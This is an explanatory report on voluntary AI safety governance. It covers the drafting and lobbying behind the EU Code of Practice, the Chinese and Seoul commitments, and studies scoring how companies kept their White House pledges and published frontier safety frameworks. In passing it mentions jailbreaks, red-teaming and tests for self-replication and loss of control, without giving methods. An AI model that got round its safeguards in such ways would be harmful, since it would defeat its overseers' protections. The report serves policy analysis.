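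The reports show what the organisations were willing to write about themselves, knowing that competitors and regulators would read it. A company with weak practices could choose not to file. The reports are easier to compare than ordinary company publications because everyone answers the same questions, so a reader can see where one developer gives a detailed answer and another a vague one. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants said that filling in the form benefited them internally, though nobody has shown that it led any of them to test a model differently.

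Organisations that report can also influence what the OECD asks next. In June 2026, the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, which drew on stakeholder feedback and another pilot. It is open to developers and to organisations that only deploy AI. OECD (2026) invited reports by 1 September 2026 for its next review.

### The EU Code of Practice, draft by draft

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code exists because legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations and described developers' duties only loosely, and formal technical standards would have taken too long to fill in the detail.

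In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, and about 1,000 people took part in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The experts chaired four working groups. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, those responsible for the safety chapter described themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The companies therefore did not draft the Code and were a small minority of the participants. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers.

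The number of participants from each group did not reflect their access, however. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, never circulated the minutes it had promised. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

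Both investigating groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and several of their sources are anonymous. But their account of the meetings is specific enough that the Commission could have corrected any errors, and the Commission did not reply to their questions before publication.

The investigators' complaint about the Commission's consultants is weaker. They found that the firms helping the AI Office had business ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers, and they took the matter to the EU Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). But the consultants seem to have organised meetings and summarised comments rather than drafted the rules. An expert on public management told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

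The companies' objections were consistent from the start. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that the first draft risked "regulatory overreach" and went beyond the AI Act. Meta used the same phrase about the second draft in a confidential paper, and Microsoft and Google also told member states that the Code exceeded the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory set these papers beside the changes between the second and third drafts:

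| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Moved to a list of other risks "for potential consideration" |
| Training data obtained from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Copyright infringement by users | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | "Make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output |

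Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical wording, which suggests that they coordinated. Both had also objected that the earlier copyright measures would make them prove their own compliance. The third draft gave them much of what they wanted on all three points.

Their lobbying may not have been the only cause. The new Commission had promised to cut regulation, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker draft. There was also a respectable argument for moving discrimination. A general-purpose model usually harms job applicants or tenants only after another company builds it into a hiring or letting tool, and that company is often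 better placed to test for bias. Critics answered that the move let the original developer leave the whole problem to its customers.

Current and former lawmakers, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission to protest that the third draft made important tests voluntary. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, again includes fundamental rights among the kinds of risk that developers of the most advanced models must consider when they look for systemic risks. However, discrimination is not among the four dangers they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories again promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, but the measure on data obtained from third parties was removed entirely. The text supports both of Benifei's claims to IAPP, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on rights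 and copyright and that developers had "obtained important concessions".

Ten days before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access to the nearly finished text. Without a public record of those conversations, outsiders can compare the third draft with the final one but cannot tell who asked for some of the changes.

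### Who signed the Code, and who refused

The Commission needed the large developers' signatures. One participant from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if those developers stayed away, and expected officials to concede just enough to get them to sign. An analyst interviewed by Tech Policy Press said the Commission wanted to prove that the AI Act did not obstruct innovation, and that well-known signatories would be the best proof. Officials also proposed a grace period for companies that signed, which they first raised in private meetings with developers. The developers could not veto the text, but threatening not to sign gave them some of the same power.

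Google cast doubt on its participation during the drafting but signed in the end. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it commented that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the initial one. Meta refused to sign, even though the drafters had softened several of the provisions it disliked. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency requirements. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

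Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. No large Chinese developer is on the list. The concessions may have won Google's signature, but nobody can know whether Google would have refused to sign the stricter second draft. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which might have been reason enough to sign.

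Companies still have a say now that the text is final. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 16 February 2026* (2026). Because the Code leaves developers considerable discretion in how they comply, how the signatories agree to interpret a phrase like "reasonable efforts" could matter as much as the wording.

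### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The alliance is an industry body, but a research institute under China's industry ministry plays a leading part in running it, so it is harder than in the West to tell a company promise from a government request.

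Much of the Chinese text resembles the White House and Seoul commitments. Its signatories promised to set up safety teams, manage risks throughout a model's life, test models before release (including by having testers attack them), and tell the public about their models' capabilities and limits. They also promised to support research on the safety of newer systems such as AI agents. The text puts more emphasis than the White House commitments on protecting training data and users' information, and less on preventing theft of the models themselves.

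The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ most in what companies promise to do when a test goes badly. At Seoul, companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The Chinese commitments include no such promise. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, had therefore made a stricter promise there than the alliance asked of its members seven months later. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a voluntary risk framework with "red lines" and "yellow lines" for dangerous capabilities.

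Rules that took effect in 2023 already required providers of public chatbots in China to assess their security and register with the authorities. A company that had done so could sign some of the commitments on testing and data protection without doing much more. The alliance did not publish successive drafts, as the EU did, so outsiders cannot tell whether members removed a stronger promise or nobody proposed one.

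### The Frontier Model Forum

A company that promises to "test for dangerous capabilities" still has to decide which tests to run. In July 2023, developers promised the White House they would set up or join a forum to develop shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a nonprofit industry body for companies that build frontier models, and much of its work is technical papers that draw on members' experience.

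To assess biological risk, for example, a developer could test the model's knowledge of laboratory methods, ask specialists to try to extract dangerous help from it, or run a controlled trial to see whether novices perform better with the model than without it. These tests vary greatly in cost and can give different results. The Forum has published a taxonomy of them, as well as papers on how to conduct safety evaluations and what a safety framework should contain. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

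Governments would struggle to do this work alone, because much of the relevant evidence comes from tests inside the companies, and publishing some of it would help the people the tests are meant to guard against. But the Forum's members decide among themselves what counts as good practice, and the Forum cannot fine a company that ignores its advice. Their choices can also affect regulation. The Commission describes the safety chapter of the EU Code as a set of "state-of-the-art practices". If regulators base their view of the state of the art on what leading developers do, those developers can help set the standard that regulators hold them to.

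### Expertise or capture?

One reason to let companies take part is that few people outside the leading developers have tested a frontier model in depth. Outsiders writing alone may demand a test that does not work or miss one that does. Another reason is that companies may be more willing to follow rules they helped write. Smuha makes a similar case for the Commission's expert group, which included industry because companies were supposed to put the guidelines into practice.

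Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry before the public. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) studied the EU's approach to AI from 2019 to 2025, including the ethics guidelines and the Code. They describe a hybrid system in which technology companies are subject to the rules and also help implement them, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*.

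Companies can weaken a rule, as the European drafts show, or they can make sure it describes what they already do. The second is harder to detect, because the text may look demanding and nobody has to delete anything. Just before the Commission published the Code, an article in Tech Policy Press argued against postponing the EU's rules partly because they "reflect what many companies already do". This was meant to reassure readers that companies could comply in time, but it also means that many signatories would have had to change little, like the four companies in the invented pledge that were already running the test. Such a rule can still be worth having if it makes a lagging developer improve, or makes it awkward for a leading one to cut back on testing later. The refusals suggest that the Code did require some companies to change. Meta probably would not have rejected it otherwise, and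 xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the parts on copyright and transparency.

One can often judge a company's objection by whether it draws on knowledge that only a developer would have. A company that explains why a test gives false results, and proposes a better one, is contributing expertise. Google and Microsoft's complaint that they would have to prove they had respected copyright was about cost and legal exposure, which the drafters could weigh without any special knowledge of AI. The red lines of 2018 are the clearest case. Industry held half the seats in the group that had to agree on whether governments should be allowed to score citizens. Engineers can say how accurately a system would do this, but they have no particular authority on whether it should be allowed.

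This suggests giving companies a large role in deciding how to test a model and a much smaller one in deciding what to prohibit. It also suggests keeping records of meetings with them. If the AI Office had circulated the minutes of its separate meetings with developers, everyone else could have seen what the developers asked for.

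## Did companies keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023?

By the end of 2024, the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping slightly more than half of what they promised. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest the companies did privately, or how much they would have done without signing.

### What the companies signed

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI became the first companies to sign the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains eight commitments.

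| Commitment | What companies promised | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias | No minimum amount of testing |
| Information sharing | Share information on dangers and broken safeguards with companies and governments | Companies only "work toward" sharing, though they do promise to join a forum |
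| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model | The benchmark for catching insiders is how the company already protects its most valuable secrets |
| Outside reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | A company can add AI to a reward scheme it already runs |
| Provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognise them | Leaves out material that people can easily tell from reality |
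| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | Companies judge which dangerous-capability results are responsible to publish |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, protect privacy and children, and empower trust and safety teams | Companies commit "generally" |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand the technology | Any amount of support counts |

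The White House called these commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and the White House announced Apple's signature in July 2024. The September signatories signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, that covered a different set of models.

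The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company therefore had not committed to red-team a new model that was weaker than GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. This included the flagship models of companies that trailed the leaders, but not a cheaper model slightly weaker than a company's flagship, even if far more people used it.

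The September text also gave companies more exceptions. They had to look for each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new clause made information sharing subject to their contracts.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked every signatory against the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

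The researchers then collected what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety frameworks, and ignored leaks and press reports. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the sixteen companies on 30 indicators. A company earned one point for an indicator if its documents gave enough evidence, and none if the evidence was weak or missing. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3 percent). Apple's points were for reporting capabilities, joining an information-sharing forum, advancing safety research and advancing privacy. The average score was 53.3 percent.

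The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the final scores contain nearly as many zeros as ones, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. Small differences in the ranking, such as OpenAI's single-point lead over Anthropic, therefore mean little.

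The published version of the study gives two averages for weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the body. The difference comes from Palantir's score. A table in the full version gives Palantir all three points, for a total of 11 out of 48 across the sixteen companies, or 22.9 percent. But in the text, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which leaves 8 out of 48, or 16.7 percent. They also write that no company got full marks, so 17 percent is the more consistent figure.

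Palantir's three disputed points also raise some of the group averages below by about one percentage point. The overall average is 52 percent in the Wang and colleagues abstract on the publisher's website, but 53 or 54 percent in other abstracts. These differences do not affect the main findings.

### Early signers and Forum members

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
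| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored far higher than other companies, and the first signatories scored far higher than the second group. These comparisons are nearly the same because all six Forum members signed in July 2023, and Inflection was the only other company to do so. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the companies that signed in September.

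Membership itself earned points because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information about risks. But that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, a small part of the 34-point gap between members and other companies.

The researchers think the first group more likely did better because its business already fitted the commitments than because it had longer to publish documents, since both groups had more than fifteen months. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased model weights has little relevance to them.

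The early signatories may also have already been doing much of what they went on to promise. The commitments allowed for this, since a company could satisfy one of them by extending an existing reward scheme. The researchers' automated search also covered actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for something it did before making the promise. Without scores for July 2023, nobody can tell how many of OpenAI's 25 points it already deserved when it signed.

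### How a company earns a point

OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The score and the report can both be true, because OpenAI did test its models and describe the tests, but the indicators do not measure how long a company spent on them.

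A low score can also mislead. Amazon got no point for external red-teaming. But in a January 2025 email to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Amazon (2025) said it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for its Nova models, drawing on their expertise in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The email, sent four weeks after the study's cut-off, suggests that Amazon had done more than its published documents showed, although developing methods with other companies is not quite the same as letting them attack the model.

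Google answered the same request with a long list of activities. It listed its signature of the Seoul commitments under information sharing and the 2024 election accord under provenance. Both are further promises, so they don't show that Google kept the ones it made in 2023.

The commitments were so vague that the researchers sometimes had to score generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On other indicators they were stricter than the companies. Salesforce said its reward scheme for reporting security flaws met the commitment on outside reporting, but it got no point because it did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

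The provenance scores are the most inflated. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on this commitment, the highest of the eight commitments, but half of them received full points despite having no audio or image models. The eight companies with such models averaged about 84 percent, which is still a good result, and most of them followed a shared industry standard for labelling content.

The free points also raise the overall average. Eight companies each received four points for provenance although they had nothing to mark, and these make up 32 of the 256 points the researchers awarded. Excluding those points and the questions they were awarded for leaves the sixteen companies with 224 of a possible 448 points, or half. For a company with twelve points in total, the four free points are a third of its score.

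### Promises that pay and promises that cost

The overall score also mixes promises that help a company sell its products with others that may delay a launch or expose a weakness.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 | Advertises the product |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Costs little |
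| State inappropriate uses | 15 | Helps shift blame to users |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 | May reveal weaknesses to critics and courts |
| Red-team for all the listed dangers | 2 | Takes time and specialist staff |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Gives officials a closer look at the model |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Lets staff hold up a launch |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Requires money and monitoring of staff |

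Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly reward companies for reporting capabilities. The other effects in the table are inferences, but they fit the scores well. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, because they had agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

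*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a separate annual survey of how much AI developers disclose, found a similar split. Twelve of 13 companies had published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four had assessed risks before release and published the results at release. Amazon, Google and Meta were not among the four, although the White House study had credited them with reporting safety evaluations a year earlier. Because the index required publication at release, the difference may reflect a stricter test rather than a decline in the companies' reporting.

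Cost does not explain every score, since no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would be cheap and good for a company's image. The commitment does not define how much help is enough, and the researchers evidently expected more than they found.

Weight security is also hard to judge, because companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, and some may have had good security without disclosing it. By 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed measures against the theft or unauthorised release of their weights. Wan and colleagues say that their index led some companies to make new disclosures. The index scored a different set of companies from the White House study, on one question instead of three, so the two results do not measure a trend. But they suggest that much of the poor result in the White House study reflected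 a lack of disclosure, not necessarily weak security.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the schemes that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran to reward outsiders for finding flaws excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models altogether. Stein-Perlman thought even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied with the commitment, which was vague.

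Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be an early step towards self-replication. Stein-Perlman's criticism is more useful than a low overall score because it identifies a specific test that a company had agreed to take seriously and apparently did not run.

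### The 2024 election accord

The White House commitments did not require companies to report their progress on each promise. Outsiders did ask companies for such reports on a later pledge about elections. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, promised to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their eight commitments included assessing their models for election risks, detecting and labeling deceptive content, working with civil society, educating voters and telling the public what they were doing.

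The signatories had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website in September, and a request for further information from the Brennan Center in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85 percent of companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments across these reports, although transparency was among their promises. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

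In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as "met", "partly met", or "not met or unreported". It accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so even "met" means only that a company gave a full and specific account of its actions. A rating of "not met or unreported" does not mean that a company broke its word, because 65.5 percent of those ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report.

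Google's ratings for educating the public depended heavily on how much detail it gave. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned its support for media literacy in general terms, and the reviewers rated the commitment partly met. In its reply to Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million investment, and the reviewers gave it the top rating. X gave Warner much less detail, writing that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation without naming any specific measures.

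The 2024 elections do not show whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election that year. The companies' safeguards may have helped, or there may have been too few convincing fakes to change a result. The accord had no agreed measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit the companies. The Brennan Center therefore recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts.

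### Did companies stay open?

The transparency index is the best available check on whether companies kept disclosing more after 2023. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to a model's effects after release, and has scored five of the first White House signatories in all three of its editions. Two of the researchers behind the White House study, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the index, so the study and the index are not fully independent.

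| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these five | 38 | 50 | 38 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The five companies' average score barely changed, although Amazon's score more than tripled and Meta's fell by 23 points. If the White House commitments made these companies more open in general, the effect was no longer visible in their scores by 2025.

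That conclusion needs some caution, because changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers used only information already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures were real, but the companies made them in response to the index, and nothing links them to the White House pledge.

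In 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. For example, a company could no longer get a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They also added four low-scoring companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The overall average fell 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49.

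Some companies did become less open, regardless of changes to the questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also published less about how it enforced its rules on misuse. Meta had described the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in its Llama 2 model, but published neither a similar description nor a technical report for Llama 4. Both companies had signed the White House commitments, and both had disclosed this kind of information before, so doing so again would not have been difficult.

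Companies also became less willing to submit transparency reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit one, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, all White House signatories, declined, and Stability AI did not respond. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

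IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, up from 64 the year before and the highest score in the index's history, but only 53.3 percent in the White House study. The index gives many points for disclosing training data, energy use and costs, which the White House did not ask companies to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's members led the White House ranking by a wide margin, but the five in the 2025 index averaged 38, slightly below the average of 42 for the other eight companies.

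Forum members are therefore not generally more open than other developers. They may have made a special effort on the White House commitments, or the commitments may have suited them because the White House wrote the first version for companies that build the most powerful models.

Two studies from 2026 found that developers still left much undisclosed. *Silent Updates* scored nine developers on how they disclose changes to a model after its release. They averaged 44.4 percent of the available points, with OpenAI the highest at 62.2 percent and Meta the lowest. *What Carries Forward?* examined 41 releases of openly available models and found that developers met an average of 8.9 out of 24 requirements for disclosing how they trained the models. Neither study used the full index, so their scores cannot be added to the table above.

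Wang and colleagues propose that six months after making commitments, companies publish a report on what they have done about each one. Anthropic already does something similar on a web page for its own commitments.

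## What did the Seoul commitments lead companies to publish and do?

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than most of the White House commitments.

Under the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them, and set out what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. None of the eight White House commitments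 had required a company to stop developing or deploying a model.

The companies choose their own thresholds, though, and take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". A company that sets its thresholds far above anything its models can do has promised very little. Companies may also change their approach, as long as they publish their reasons.

### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An entry dated 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened, names eight companies as examples. The list contained twelve frameworks by March and the same twelve in December 2025. By then, twenty companies had signed the commitments, four of them after Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

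| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul (3) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | – | – |
| Signed at Seoul without one (13) | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined later (4) | Magic, Nvidia | – | 01.AI, MiniMax |

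IBM summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices.

Only companies that had no framework before Seoul can provide evidence that the commitments had an effect. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI adopted its own later that year, as an executive noted in the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit. All three had therefore already met the commitment to publish when they made it.

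Of the thirteen companies that had no framework when they signed the Seoul commitments, seven later published one. The timing suggests that the commitments were a large part of the reason. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, when no law in force required them to. As a rough comparison, Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework. But companies that were willing to write a framework may also have been more willing to sign. The EU was also already drafting a code that would require a similar document, so the Seoul deadline may only have made some companies publish sooner. Still, this is better evidence that a pledge had an effect than any available for the White House commitments.

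The six companies that published nothing are evidence of the pledge's limits. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework.

### From a threshold to a decision

The rules on biological and chemical weapons in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes at length, are a good example of how these documents work.

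OpenAI defines two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with basic training in a relevant field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done using the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a known threat from start to finish without human help.

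The company then evaluates the model. Testers have to try hard to draw out its full abilities, because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. An uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model's help with novices who do not, comes closest to testing what the threshold describes. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models they graded in 2026. Anthropic has supported a trial in a real laboratory, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

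If the model reaches "High", OpenAI must protect it from theft during development and, before releasing it, put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Someone must then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can override the group.

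The difficulty comes mostly from words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Suppose that science students complete six of ten laboratory steps with the model's help and four of the ten without it. OpenAI's definition does not settle whether two extra steps are meaningful, and the people who must decide are also waiting to launch a product.

Some of the twelve published frameworks lack parts that the companies promised at Seoul. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds, which are central to the commitments, in only nine. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. Nine described conditions for halting a release, eight described conditions for halting development, and Cohere described neither. Only six companies, fewer than a third of all signatories, described both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta,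 Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Scores for the twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, from 0 percent for a practice the company never mentions to 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it supervises the whole process. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

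Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29 percent, compared with 16 percent for the nine that published theirs afterwards. The commitments therefore seem to have led more companies to publish frameworks, but most of the new ones were less thorough.

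These marks are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A more realistic target is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which would be 54 percent, three times the median. (The paper also gives this figure as 51 percent, because it uses two different ceilings for risk analysis. The lower ceiling is the same as OpenAI's own score, which could only be right if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that category, so 54 percent is more plausible.)

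Immature science does not easily explain the gap between 18 and 54 percent. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks or airlines. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Other gaps are harder to close. No company had a real process for identifying unforeseen kinds of danger, and most described research they hoped to do on loss of control rather than safeguards against it.

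SaferAI scored only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company can promise an audit and then hire a weak auditor, or do careful work that it never describes. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third with a score of 24 percent.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also assesses companies' conduct. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows the Seoul signatories among the nine companies.

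| Company | SaferAI score for the framework (2025) | Safety Index grade for the framework (2026) | Safety Index overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | 0.88 |
| Mistral | No framework | F | 0.33 |

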